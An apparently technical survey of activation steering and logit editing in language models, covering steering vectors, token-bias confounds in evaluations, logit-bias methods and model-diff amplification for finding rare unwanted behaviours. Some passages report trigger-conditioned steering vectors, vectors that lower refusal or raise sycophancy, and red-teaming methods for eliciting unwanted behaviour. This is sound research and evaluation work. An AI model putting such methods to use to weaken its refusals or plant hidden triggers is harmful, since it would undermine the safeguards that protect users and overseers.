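An attention head computes weights, which determine how much it reads from each earlier token, and values, which determine what it copies. A steering vector could change either. Sinii and colleagues tested this in the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the vector they had trained for the point just before that layer. When the vector skipped the whole layer, it worked about as well as the vector trained for the very end. When it skipped only the attention, it kept more than half of its accuracy gain. Feeding it into the values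 of one head recovered the rest, while feeding it into any head's weight computation did little.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced how a whole network responds to vectors that make chat models refuse requests more or less often. In three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they estimated each connection's contribution from gradients averaged over ten steering strengths, because the gradient at a single strength can give a poor estimate of the effect of strong steering. About a tenth of the connections after the steered layer recovered 85% of the effect. They then blocked one route at a time during generation.

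| Route blocked | Average loss of steering effect |
|---|---|
| Attention weights kept at their unsteered values | 9% |
| Attention values kept at their unsteered values | 64% |
| Only v itself removed from the input to the values | 47% |
| Only v itself removed from the input to the feedforward networks | 45% |

As the third row shows, part of the indirect effect is as fixed across prompts as the direct effect. If every token carries the same v, a head that averages over tokens copies the same transformed v whatever its weights are, because the weights sum to 1. Normalisation changes the size of the copy, but its direction is the same in every prompt. That direction differs from v's and favours other tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, the top tokens of one refusal vector included "disambiguazione" and "httphttps", while the versions that individual heads wrote gave "never", "prohibition" and "forbidding".

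Later layers can also give quite different vectors similar effects. In two of the models, Cheng and colleagues compared a difference-of-means vector with two trained vectors. The cosines between them were only 0.10 to 0.42, but their main connections overlapped by about 90% or more, and the connections found for one vector carried most of the effect of the others. Braun found that seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions but steered about equally well.

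The small role of attention weights may be specific to this kind of steering. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) studied vectors added to the queries, which a head uses to compute its attention weights. Those vectors redirected attention, which accounted for much of the loss of general ability that came with steering.

### One vector, different words

Several kinds of experiment show directly that one vector can act differently in different contexts. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) built middle-layer vectors that push Llama 3.1 8B towards a target word. The average steering score was 1.28 when the text so far was about the same concept as the target, 0.66 when it was about a related concept, and low when it was about an unrelated one. A vector made by subtracting input embeddings had little success steering towards the target word and disrupted the text whatever its topic.

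In a more extreme case, *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) trained a vector to produce a behaviour only when the prompt contained a trigger. The same vector was always added at the last token, yet the behaviour appeared only with the trigger. The vector worked almost perfectly on new examples like those in training but poorly on a broader test. The paper suggests that such a vector could work by making attention match the trigger's tokens when they are in the prompt.

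Nadaf (2026, *Steerable but Not Decodable*) studied function vectors, which are meant to make a model perform a task without examples. For 12 tasks and six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Nadaf subtracted the average state on plain prompts from the average state on prompts with 15 worked examples. Steering with these vectors gave the correct past tense for 82% to 98% of verbs, depending on the model, and the correct plural for 85% to 100% of nouns. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best strength and layer for each task.

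The top tokens of these vectors were incoherent even where steering was more than 90% accurate, so the vectors weren't simply promoting a list of answers. The tasks also need answers that depend on the input, and no fixed set of token bonuses could turn both "go" into "went" and "see" into "saw". A fixed bonus could still help by suppressing irrelevant continuations, which would let an answer the model already favoured come through. Consistent with this, steering worked best on tasks that the models could partly do without it.

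Another comparison adds the same vector to models whose later layers differ. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning, often after writing "Wait". They built a vector from layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, using tokens shortly before the backtracking began. Adding it made a reasoning model fine-tuned from Llama backtrack, but not Llama itself.

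Ward and colleagues tested whether the vector directly raised the logits of "wait" and "but", and found that it did not project significantly onto those tokens in either model's unembedding matrix. Vectors from later layers did, but they steered less well. The difference between the two models must therefore come mostly from how their later layers process the vector. However, the main measure was the share of words such as "wait" and "hmm", which random noise also raised somewhat, and the team tested only one reasoning model.

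### Different layers, similar final shifts

Vectors added at different layers can change the last state in similar directions, even though later layers transform them so much. Sinii and colleagues trained one mathematics vector per layer, added each alone to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and averaged the change in the last state. The average changes from any two layers before the last had a cosine of at least 0.75, though they fell into two loose groups, layers 0 to 17 and layers 18 to 26. The average change from the last layer's vector had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the others.

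The vectors reached that common result without turning into one another. As an early vector's effect passed through a later layer, it was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained for that layer. The team also trained vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the originals, and neither performed as well as its original. So different layers seem to need different directions to produce much the same shift at the end.

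Despite this convergence, the accuracy results suggest that some vectors do more than apply a fixed token bias. The last-layer vector is the best fixed shift that training found, and it closed only a little over half of the accuracy gap between the untrained and fully trained Qwen models. The vector one layer earlier closed more of it. Unless training missed a better last-layer vector, the extra gain must come from the part of the shift that varies with context, which averaging over contexts hides.

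The token changes seem to fit the same pattern. The earlier vector still promoted "To" at the start of the answer, but it also replaced "solution" with "calculations" partway through and favoured Python comment markers over continuing a sentence.

### Can the unembedding's rows write as well as read?

The logit lens reads a middle-layer state by comparing it with the unembedding's rows. It is tempting to use the same rows for writing, by adding u_t at a middle layer to make token t more likely. But the gradient formula implies that the most efficient small push towards t is J(x)ᵀu_t, which equals u_t only if the later layers do nothing. Averaging over prompts gives one direction per token:

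v_t = (average of J(x))ᵀ u_t

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, gives each token t a direction v_t that accounts for the average response of the later layers. This average usually includes effects on later positions as well as the current one. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the lens to interpret steering directions. It ranks tokens by the dot product of the steering direction with each v_t, which gives a middle-layer version of the list in Wv that includes the later layers' average response.

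Steering at a middle layer also spreads across tokens. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) gives the side effect on token t of steering towards token s as roughly proportional to v_t · v_s, divided by the length of v_s. This is the earlier dot-product rule, with each token's row of W pulled back through the later layers. Tokens whose rows are far apart in W can therefore be close together at layer 15, and vice versa.

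Murphy and Brostow took a word's vector from one language model, converted it to another model's coordinates with a linear map fitted on other words, and added it there. They compared the side effects on 2,499 other words with those of the second model's own Jacobian-lens vector. Roughly a quarter to a third of the way up the network, the rank correlation was about 0.85 for converted Jacobian-lens vectors and 0.44 to 0.48 for converted unembedding rows. The rows reached 0.68 halfway up and came within 0.10 of the Jacobian-lens vectors near the top. The comparison favours the Jacobian lens because its own vector is the reference, but one would expect the gap to narrow as fewer layers remain.

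Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct control in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, using a small adapter they had trained to feed images to GLM-5.2, a text model with 743 billion parameters. They added a direction for "cat" to the image tokens covering a dog in a photo, scaled to 0.2 times the average length of the states there. They tested 12 images at two layers each. With the Jacobian-lens direction, the logit of "cat" overtook that of "dog" in 22 to 24 of the 24 trials. With the unembedding row for "cat", at the same length and place, this happened in at most one trial.

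The edit was also selective. The model still named the animal's colour correctly in 11 of 12 trials, and adding the direction to the words of the question instead of the image changed nothing.

So writing with unembedding rows failed here, although a logit lens reads with exactly those directions. The test was hard for the rows because the edited tokens came before the answer. The added row had no direct path to the answer's logits, so its effect depended entirely on later layers that respond to other directions. Adding the same row at the answer's own position just before the unembedding would raise the logit for "cat" by construction. A difference of means between cat and dog images also failed, so the failure isn't specific to unembedding rows. The Jacobian lens isn't guaranteed to work either. The same method flipped at most 1 of 12 trials at any strength on Qwen3 models with 4 to 14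 billion parameters, which had answered the unedited images correctly.

### A vector that follows the answer letter

The letter experiments by Gao and colleagues show that a vector can have effects on its way to the output that its builders did not intend. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on NormBank, a dataset that labels the same behaviour as taboo, normal or expected depending on the circumstances. For each pair of labels, they built a vector by averaging the difference in state at the last token before the answer, about three quarters of the way up the network. They fixed the vector, layer and strength before testing, and no combination of setting and behaviour appeared in both the training and the test data.

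The table lists all six assignments of the letters, including the two mentioned earlier. For each, it shows how much steering widened the log-likelihood gap in favour of the target's old letter and in favour of its intended meaning, after subtracting the average effect of five random vectors of equal length.

| Meaning of A, B, C in the test | Towards the old letter | Towards the intended meaning |
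|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (as built) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The vector favoured the old letter in every reassignment. The letter also had a fixed place on the page, so the team next varied the meanings, the row order and the labels themselves (A/B/C, X/Y/Z or 1/2/3), for 108 combinations. In all four models, the vector's effect depended more on the label's place in its sequence than on its row. A vector built to favour C also favoured Z and 3, though less strongly, so its effect can't be only a boost to the token "C". Qwen was an exception in this larger test, with the effect depending more on the meaning than on the label.

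When Gao and colleagues built the vector from the end of the scenario, before the answer options appeared, the letter effect fell by 98%. With vectors of equal length, the effect halfway up the network was smaller on the old letter than on the meaning, but from about 60% of the way up it was larger on the old letter.

To find which part of the vector was responsible, they computed the gradient of the difference between two letters' logits with respect to the state, over many training prompts. The 2 to 16 main directions of these gradients form what they call an output-sensitive subspace. At a middle or late layer, this subspace plays the same role as the strong singular directions of W at the end, but it is specific to the answer letters. The small component mentioned earlier is the part of the steering vector inside this subspace. It has 15.4% of the vector's squared length and kept 96.3%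 of the letter effect, while the rest of the vector kept only 1.0%.

Some of that concentration follows from the method, since the researchers chose the subspace for its power to move the letters. The more informative result is that removing the letter component didn't make the vector follow the meaning any better, so on this dataset that component wasn't masking a useful one. A plain average of the letter gradients, scaled to the same length as the steering vector, moved the letters about twice as far.

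The pattern held for a different method that steers selected attention heads, in the three models where that method worked. It also held on average for MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence implies another, though Qwen again followed the meaning. It reversed on Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of everyday actions rated bad, ok or good, where the models followed the meaning under all five reassignments. But for that dataset the researchers steered at middle layers and with a slightly higher strength, and the pairs described different actions instead of one behaviour in two settings. Since letter-following emerges late in the network, the choice of layer could explain part of the reversal.

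### Does steering recreate a natural state?

A difference of means is computed from the model's own activations. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested whether adding a vector of this kind puts the model into a state it would normally reach when doing the task. They used function vectors, built from the outputs of selected attention heads, and added them at blocks 7 and 8. They chose two settings where steering worked well, past tenses in a Qwen model and English-to-Spanish translation in a Llama model.

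Each test prompt contained ten worked examples with their answers shuffled, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. As a reference, the team replaced the last token's state with the one from the correctly ordered prompt, at the steered layer and every layer after it. The table gives the effect of other edits on the correct answer's log-odds as a share of the gain from this replacement.

| Edit at the steered layer only | Qwen | Llama |
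|---|---|---|
| Swap in the state from the correct prompt | 1% | −2% |
| Steering vector, scaled to the natural change | 1% | 2% |
| Steering vector at its working strength | 54% | 82% |
| Other task-related directions of the same length | 61% to 67% | −32% to 8% |

At the strength where steering worked, the vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, so steering didn't work by restoring the model's normal state at that point. In Qwen, the effect also wasn't specific to the task, because other structured directions did as well or better, although a random one reached only 18%.

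The swap tests only the last token at an early layer, where the model may not yet have gathered the information in the examples. Shih and colleagues accept that the natural task state could be in other tokens or form later, so the result doesn't rule out that steering produces this state in later layers. But another test found no sign that this happens quickly. When they subtracted the vector a few layers after adding it, the task-specific effect vanished. Much of the effect survived only when they subtracted the vector late, at depths where comparison directions had also begun to affect the answer.

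For contrast, the same team fine-tuned a model to write down the state of a small puzzle after every move. They then edited a low-dimensional part of the activation at one written state, without changing the visible text. On two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, against about 2% for random edits of the same rank. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the model was computing from the edited value. A function vector reached the target state 64% of the time on one version, but only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay in the part of the activation that the successful edits changed, so similar answers can come from quite different internal changes.

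### How much steering is a token bias in disguise?

This suspicion applies most to results from vectors that are built from answer letters, added late in the network and scored with the same letters. The contrastive method of Panickssery and colleagues builds its vectors from answer letters, and many later evaluations use the same kind of data. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025), for example, builds vectors against social bias from pairs of questions that differ only in the answer letter. Tan and colleagues found that randomising the letters during construction helps but isn't enough. Calibrating the model's logits doesn't fix the problem either, because it changes a letter's initial probability but not how strongly the vector shifts it.

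The bias can also favour a kind of answer instead of a letter. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) splits the gain from debiasing vectors into a change in how often the model picks "unknown" and a change in its preference between the named groups. The effect on "unknown" kept its sign when the researchers resampled the data, but the effect on preference was positive in only 67% of the resamples. Some of the new "unknown" answers were wrong because the question had stated the answer.

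Letter scores can also understate what a vector does. Gao and colleagues tested published vectors for two Llama 2 chat models by having three language models grade 918 open-ended answers, and checked 180 of them against human ratings. The refusal vector raised the letter score a great deal but didn't make the models refuse more in open-ended answers. The sycophancy vector lowered the letter score slightly but made open-ended answers clearly more sycophantic. The hallucination vector worked in both tests.

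Nobody has rerun enough published experiments to say what share of the results would hold up after accounting for token bias. A reasonable guess is that a good part of the multiple-choice gains from late-layer vectors comes from a bias toward particular letters or answer types, with large differences between models and datasets. Token bias is a much weaker explanation for the effects of vectors that work in early or middle layers and change free-form text, especially on tasks where the right answer differs with every input. It can still account for part of those effects. When Shih and colleagues remapped the output labels, the unsteered models followed the new labels, but part of the steering effect stayed with the old ones.

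Most of the tests that would settle a particular case are easy to run. Changing the labels after fixing the vector detects letter-following, and subtracting αv before the unembedding removes the direct effect. Neither test detects a fixed bias that later layers write, so the strongest test compares steering with the best fixed shift at the last layer, or with a simple prompt that imitates that shift. Sinii and colleagues made the prompt comparison by adding "To" to the prompt. Few steering papers include such a baseline, and without it a gain in the target behaviour doesn't show that steering inside the model was necessary.

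## Editing the logits directly

A logit intervention comes after the last layer and the final normalisation, so the softmax receives exactly the changes the designer chose. The methods differ mainly in where those changes come from and whether they depend on the text so far.

### A fixed bonus for chosen tokens

The simplest kind, like the +2 on "help" in the first section, adds the same numbers at every step:

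z_t becomes z_t + δ if t is a target token, and stays z_t otherwise

Many services and tools already offer this control. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) lists providers such as OpenAI, Microsoft Azure and Fireworks, and programs for running open models such as llama.cpp and LM Studio.

A bonus can raise one token's logit without changing any other, which a residual-stream edit can't do because the logit changes it produces must lie in a d-dimensional subspace.

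A logit edit can also rule a token out completely, since setting its logit to minus infinity gives it a probability of exactly zero. A residual edit can't do this because of normalisation. With RMSNorm, the normalised state always has length √d, so the logit of token t stays between −‖u_t‖√d and +‖u_t‖√d (counting the learned gain as part of u_t), and the token keeps some probability however large the edit. Exact masking is useful for forcing a format such as JSON, where a program blocks every token that would break the syntax at that point.

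Adding δ to a target token's logit raises its log-odds over any non-target token by exactly δ, in every context and however large δ is. A residual edit loses this property once it is strong enough for normalisation to shrink the original logits.

Probabilities don't change in a straight line, though. A token that starts with probability P ends with

P·e^δ / (1 − P + P·e^δ)

The table applies this to a context where the target is a plausible next token and two contexts where it isn't.

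| Starting probability | δ = 2 | δ = 5 | δ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 94% | 99.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 13% | 75% |
| 0.001% | 0.007% | 0.15% | 2.9% |

A small bonus matters mostly where the token was already plausible, so a fixed edit has some sensitivity to context. A large bonus removes that sensitivity. At δ = 8, a word with a probability of 1 in 100,000 rises to about 1 in 35, which is enough to ruin a paragraph on any subject. This failure differs from the one in the residual stream because the edit doesn't make any unrelated token more likely.

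A vector in the middle layers can be more selective than a fixed logit bonus, which relies entirely on the model already giving the word a low probability where it doesn't belong. The word vectors in *AutoLexSteer* had little effect on unrelated subjects, raising the perplexity of continuations by only 0.08 on average.

### How much can one fixed vector do?

Cohen and colleagues asked how much a single bias vector could improve a model if all V entries were chosen well. They start from the ideal correction, which adds log Z(context, t) to the logit of each token t. Here Z(context, t) is the average of exp(r/τ) over the answers the model would write after choosing t, where r is the reward for a finished answer and the constant τ controls how far the corrected model may move from the original. This correction depends on the prompt and on everything written since.

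A fixed vector b reproduces this correction exactly if

log Z(context, t) = b_t + c(context)

for every token and every context. The term c may vary freely, since all tokens share it. So a fixed bias is optimal when the ideal correction always has the same pattern across tokens.

If the pattern varies, let ε be the largest distance between the ideal pattern and the fixed one, measured as the length of their difference over the whole vocabulary. Cohen and colleagues prove that the average reward then rises by at least

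(V₀/R)(1 − e^(−R/τ)) − Rε√(T/8)

where R is the maximum reward, T is the length of the answer in tokens, and V₀ is the variance of the reward for a typical prompt. For answers that are simply right or wrong, R is 1 and V₀ can't exceed 0.25. At a length of 2,048 tokens the second term is 16ε, so the formula promises an improvement only if ε is below about 0.016. Real corrections are very unlikely to be that uniform across tens of thousands of tokens. The guarantee is too weak to use in practice, and the case for the method rests on its measured results.

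To estimate b, the team ran the model on training problems and collected the tokens it chose in correct answers. They weighted each occurrence by one over the probability the model had given that token, to avoid favoring tokens just for being common. The vector for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct raised accuracy on MATH, which consists of competition problems, from 30.3% to 33.1%. With 5,000 test problems and a margin of about 1.3 points on each figure, the gain is probably real. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, but that test had only 45 questions.

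The learned vector mostly promoted layout, mathematical delimiters, digits and a decisive ending, which correct solutions share across problems. It suppressed restatements of the question and tutorial-style digressions. A version that forced groups of similar-looking tokens to share one of 32 bias values did little better than the original model, so the useful information was in the biases of individual tokens.

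A second experiment rewarded short answers. The fixed vector cut Llama's average length on MATH from 941 tokens to 864 and left Qwen3-4B's at about 1,018. Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning cut the averages to 466 for Llama and 276 for Qwen3-4B. Which steps a model can safely skip depends on the problem, but a fixed vector is the same for every problem.

When a model has only two possible answers, adding a fixed bonus to one label's logit moves the point at which the model switches from one answer to the other, but it doesn't change how the questions rank by how strongly the model favors that label. The bonus therefore can't make the model better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

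Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, found a steering vector that did little more than this. The model had to decide whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. Llama 3.2 1B Instruct always answered "entailment", so it missed all 4,957 contradictions in the test. For example, it accepted that if Alice is married to Bob, then Alice is married to Alice. The researchers subtracted the average state on wrong answers from the average state on right ones and added the result at layer 13 of 16. When they steered only the questions whose answer was "contradiction", accuracy on those reached 100%.

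They then applied the vector to logical rules that the model already handled well, and accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the steered model labelled valid inferences as contradictions. The way they built the vector explains this. Almost all of the model's right answers were "entailment" for an entailment, and almost all of its wrong answers were "entailment" for a contradiction, so right and wrong answers differed mainly in which label was correct. On three other reasoning benchmarks, adding a bonus directly to the label's logit had the same effect as the vector. Late in the network, then, a residual-stream edit can have the main weakness of a fixed token bias, while its effect still depends on the normalisation and the unembedding.

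### A bonus for likely tokens only

One way to stop a bonus from forcing words in where they don't belong is to restrict it to tokens the model already considers likely. At each step one takes the k tokens with the highest logits, chooses a favoured set F among them, and adds δ to those alone:

z_t becomes z_t + δ if t is in F(context), and stays z_t otherwise

SWAI, the method of An and colleagues, chooses F with a table of token scores that it computes once from labelled text. The texts come in classes, such as news articles rewritten at elementary, intermediate and advanced reading levels. To score token t for class r:

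1. Count how often t appears in the texts of class r and how often in all the others. Add a small amount to both counts (1% of the token's total count), so that a token missing from one side doesn't produce an infinite score.
2. Turn each count into odds, meaning the count divided by the number of all other tokens on that side, and take the logarithm of the ratio of the two odds.
3. Divide by the standard error, approximately √(1/c_r + 1/c_other), where c_r and c_other are the two smoothed counts.

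Suppose the elementary texts contain 100,000 tokens and the others 200,000. A token that appears 100 times in each has about twice the odds in the elementary texts, so its log ratio is 0.69. The standard error is 0.14 and the score is about 4.9. A token that appears twice in each has the same log ratio but a score of only 0.69, because a difference based on so few occurrences could easily be chance. In the real table, the top elementary tokens include "people", "very" and "they", and the top advanced ones include "being", "as" and "by".

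At each step, SWAI takes the model's 100 most likely tokens, ranks them by score and adds 1.5 to the logits of the top 50. This is a much broader edit than boosting a list of keywords. Since all 50 tokens gain the same amount, their probabilities relative to one another don't change. Even if the bonus δ were very large, the model would still choose among 50 tokens that suit the context, whereas a very large push in the residual stream leads to the same prediction for every prompt.

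The table gives the share of texts that a GPT-4o grader placed in the intended class. Guessing would score about a third on the first two tasks and a half on the third. The first two columns are for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Reading level | Politeness | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.1% | 56.7% | 50.3% |
| GeDi | 39.0% | 22.1% | 52.6% |
| DExperts | 35.1% | 68.8% | 76.9% |
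| SWAI | 84.5% | 77.2% | 78.3% |

The reading-level result is the strongest. Gemini 3.5 Flash, used as a second evaluator, gave 85.2%, and three human readers identified the intended level for 78% of the elementary texts, 63% of the intermediate ones and 73% of the advanced ones. Perplexity was 8.9, compared with 12.0 for prompting. In the politeness test, perplexity rose from 18.6 to 25.9, so some of the gain there came with a loss of fluency.

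The toxicity figure makes SWAI look better than it is. SWAI produced recognisably toxic text in only 38% of the cases that called for it, and DExperts had a slightly higher F1 score, which balances misses against false alarms (0.585 against SWAI's 0.552).

The baselines are also weak. An and colleagues used base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, so prompting them for elementary English is a poor baseline. For DExperts on reading level, the chance-corrected agreement between intended and judged class was exactly zero. That happens when all the texts share one intended class or one judged class, so the comparison provides little evidence about DExperts.

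The experiments show that the scores matter. When the researchers shuffled the scores among tokens and changed nothing else, accuracy fell by 28 to 46 points on the three reading levels. When they replaced the elementary table with the advanced one, accuracy on elementary texts fell from 91.7% to 9.5%. They also measured how much of each output was made up of the tokens most typical of each class. The target class's share rose, and the other classes' shares stayed level or fell. This is a rare direct check for spread in generated text, although it covers only tokens typical of some class.

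Of the four bonuses tested on reading level, 1.5 gave the highest accuracy. Accuracy was only 64.7% at 1.0, and it declined at 2.0 and 2.5. The log-odds of each choice changed linearly with the bonus throughout, so the decline must come from the generated text, where less fitting words accumulated and became context for later choices.

### Against activation steering

An and colleagues compared SWAI with prompting and other logit methods, but not with activation steering, so their results can't show that editing logits works better than editing the residual stream.

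A follow-up does include that comparison, for a different type of model. An and Han (2026), in *DLM-SWAI*, worked with diffusion language models, which start from a block of blank positions and fill them in over many steps, the most confident ones first. They drop the restriction to likely tokens and add a bias to every token in the vocabulary at every blank position:

b_t = λ · clip(score of t, −8, 8)

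Clipping sets any score above 8 to 8 and any below −8 to −8. The activation baseline takes a steering direction from contrasting sets of prompts and applies it to the residual stream at every step. The table shows accuracy for two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Model | Task | Prompting | Activation steering | Logit bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | Reading level | 34.9% | 40.5% | 56.5% |
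| Dream | Reading level | 30.5% | 25.6% | 65.5% |
| LLaDA | Politeness | 63.2% | 31.0% | 64.0% |
| Dream | Politeness | 52.6% | 42.5% | 60.5% |

The logit bias did best in all four cases, though only narrowly on politeness with LLaDA. It also produced more fluent text. On reading level with Dream, its text had a perplexity of 47, compared with 150 for activation steering. On toxicity, plain prompting did slightly better than the logit bias (56.5% against 54.0%), and activation steering came last at 41.8%.

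The margin over activation steering is weak evidence that logit biases work better in general. In two of the four cases, the activation steering baseline scored below the one in three expected from guessing, which suggests that it was barely working. It was a single adapted method that underperformed a prompt, so it poorly represents activation steering as a whole. Diffusion models also suit a logit bias unusually well, since the bias affects both the choice of token and the order in which positions are filled. The most important comparison here, between a well-tuned steering vector and a SWAI-style bias in an ordinary language model, is still missing.

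In the follow-up, An and Han found that accuracy on politeness kept rising as they raised the bias strength λ, but the text became incoherent. At λ = 2.0, one request turned into "for you please for for you", repeated. Accuracy could still improve because the grader had instructions to judge politeness separately from fluency. An and Han settled on 0.5 for Dream and 0.7 for LLaDA, the largest values that still gave coherent text.

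This collapse follows from the formula. At λ = 2.0, the logit of a token with a score of 8 rises by 16, which multiplies its odds by almost nine million and outweighs any preference the context creates. In the politeness table that An and colleagues published for Llama, only five tokens score above 8: "Thanks", "help", "for", "please" and "you". The broken output uses three of them. Without a candidate filter, then, a strong logit bias, like a strong steering vector, reduces the output to a few tokens that no longer depend on the prompt.

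### Adding a second distribution

The edits described so far take their numbers from a table. More elaborate edits compute them at each step from a second prediction of the next token, so a word's bonus can be large in one sentence and negative in the next.

*Contrastive Decoding* (2022) introduced an influential version, which scores each token by

log P_expert(t) − log P_amateur(t)

The expert is a large model and the amateur is a small one from the same family, for example GPT-2 XL and GPT-2 Small. Both have faults such as repetition, but these are worse in the small model, so the subtraction favours what the large model does better.

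On its own, the formula can rank very unlikely tokens above sensible ones. A token with a probability of one in a billion under the expert and one in a trillion under the amateur scores 6.9, while a sensible word with probabilities of 50% and 30% scores 0.5. The method therefore considers only tokens whose probability under the expert is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's, and gives all others a score of minus infinity, as *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022) describes. This is like SWAI's candidate set, except that the number of candidates shrinks when the expert gives its top token a high probability.

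A later formula, which *Speculative Contrastive Decoding* (2023) sets beside the original, uses logits and keeps the expert's own prediction as the starting point:

(1 + β)z_expert − βz_amateur = z_expert + β(z_expert − z_amateur)

With β = 0, this is the expert unchanged. DExperts has a similar form, but a third model, the base model, generates the text, and the expert and anti-expert are trained on wanted and unwanted text respectively. It also restricts the change to tokens that pass the base model's own filter. The expert and anti-expert are extra models that must be trained and then run at every token. The next section covers methods that use the difference between a model and its own earlier version.

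A 2026 method called LogitTilt gets its second distribution from the model that is writing, by also running it with added text that favours the behaviour in question. Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, use it to test whether a model will ever show an unwanted behaviour. Unlike the contrastive methods, it adds the two log-probabilities:

z_t = log P(t) + β log P₂(t)

Adding log-probabilities multiplies the probabilities, so the result favours tokens that are plausible under both distributions. If the first distribution gives three tokens 60%, 30% and 10%, and the second gives them 10%, 30% and 60%, then β = 1 makes the middle token the most likely, at 43%. When the two distributions agree, the result is sharper than either, so 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%. For a given context, the log-odds between any two tokens still change linearly with β.

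Skapars and Manino compared the context-dependent distribution with a fixed token bias on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. For the fixed bias, the model supplied words related to the behaviour, and those words received the same bonuses at every step. A grader scored how strongly the behaviour appeared in 100 simulated conversations. Repeated sampling without steering, keeping the best of several attempts, scored 51.0%, the fixed bias 64.7%, and the context-dependent distribution 99.5%. The three methods used about the same amount of computation.

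The stronger method's outputs were also closer to what the model would normally write. The unsteered model gave their tokens a geometric mean probability of 37%, compared with 25% for the fixed bias and 28% for repeated sampling. Sharpening may explain some of the difference, but it had only a minor effect on the results in a separate test.

Both methods edit the logits, so the place of intervention can't explain the gap between them. Only one of them responds to the conversation, but they also differ in coverage. The fixed bias came from one short request for related words, while the second distribution gives a probability to every token. A cleaner test would average the log-probabilities of the second distribution over many conversations and add that average as a fixed bias. Still, the result agrees with the formula of Cohen and colleagues, in which the ideal correction depends on the context,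 and with their finding that fine-tuning shortened answers far more than any fixed vector could. Some of the shortcomings people attribute to steering through the unembedding probably come from using a fixed edit, and would remain if one applied the same edit to the logits.

### What a token-level edit leaves out

Adding a bonus to a token's logit changes which token comes next without changing the internal state that produced the logits. If a bonus makes the model write "unfortunately", the layers process that word as part of the text from then on, but until it appears they compute exactly what they would have without the bonus. A vector added in the middle layers can change the plan of a sentence before the model writes any of it.

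Editing the logits can change more than vocabulary, because each token the model chooses affects the ones that follow. The strongest cues for advanced English in An and Han's tables are function words and endings such as "being", "-ed" and "by". Once the model has written "-ed", the rest of the sentence has to fit it, so adjusting the logits of a few word endings can change the grammar of whole clauses.

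Editing the logits directly works only if the trait makes particular tokens more or less likely, and many traits affect few tokens. An and Han counted the tokens that scored above 3 for each reading level and found 88 for elementary, 42 for advanced and one for intermediate. Their human readers recognised 92% of the elementary texts but only 57% of the intermediate ones. Honesty or sound reasoning would presumably be even harder to steer this way, because an honest answer and a dishonest one can use nearly the same words.

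A word list can also capture the wrong thing. In the toxicity table for SWAI, the highest-scoring toxic token is "you", above any insult, and quotation marks, "her" and "I" are all in the top ten. The top non-toxic tokens include "the", "government", "million" and several digits. Evidently, much of the difference between the two sets of texts is that one contains more dialogue and the other more news. Using this table to push a model away from toxicity would also push it towards writing like a newspaper. A difference of means in the residual stream has the same flaw. Editing the logits instead doesn't fix it, but makes it easy to spot because anyone can read the table.

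Another problem is that a word may span several tokens. A rare name may be split into three or four, and a bonus on the first also favours every other word that begins with it. Methods that recompute the bonus at each step handle this better, because the second distribution already reflects the tokens written so far. They need the model's full next-token probabilities and at least two predictions per token, so they can't be used with a service that returns only text.

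## Amplifying the difference between two models, in logits and in activations

Fine-tuning a model can change it in ways its developers didn't intend, and some of those changes appear in only one conversation in thousands. Developers who still have the earlier version can amplify the differences between it and the fine-tuned model, which makes rare changes easier to see. Researchers have done this with the logits and with the residual stream, sometimes on the same fine-tuned models, which allows an unusually close comparison of the two kinds of intervention.

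### How logit difference amplification works

In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire described the logit version, now usually known as logit difference amplification. It needs the model from before the training and the model from after it, and it works one token at a time:

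1. Run both models on the same text, which gives the logits z_B (before) and z_FT (after).
2. Compute z_amp = z_FT + α(z_FT − z_B).
3. Sample the next token from z_amp, append it to the text for both models, and repeat.

Setting α = 0 gives the fine-tuned model, and α = −1 gives the original. Positive values go past the fine-tuned model in the direction that training moved it. The arithmetic is the same as in the contrastive methods of the previous section, with the original model replacing the amateur.

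The table follows one made-up step, in which fine-tuning has slightly raised an unwelcome word that the model still almost never picks.

| Token | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after | Amplified, α = 1 | Amplified, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talk | 6 | 6 | 88.0% | 81.3% | 70.5% | 21.2% |
| leave | 4 | 4.5 | 11.9% | 18.1% | 25.9% | 21.2% |
| force | −1 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 3.5% | 57.6% |

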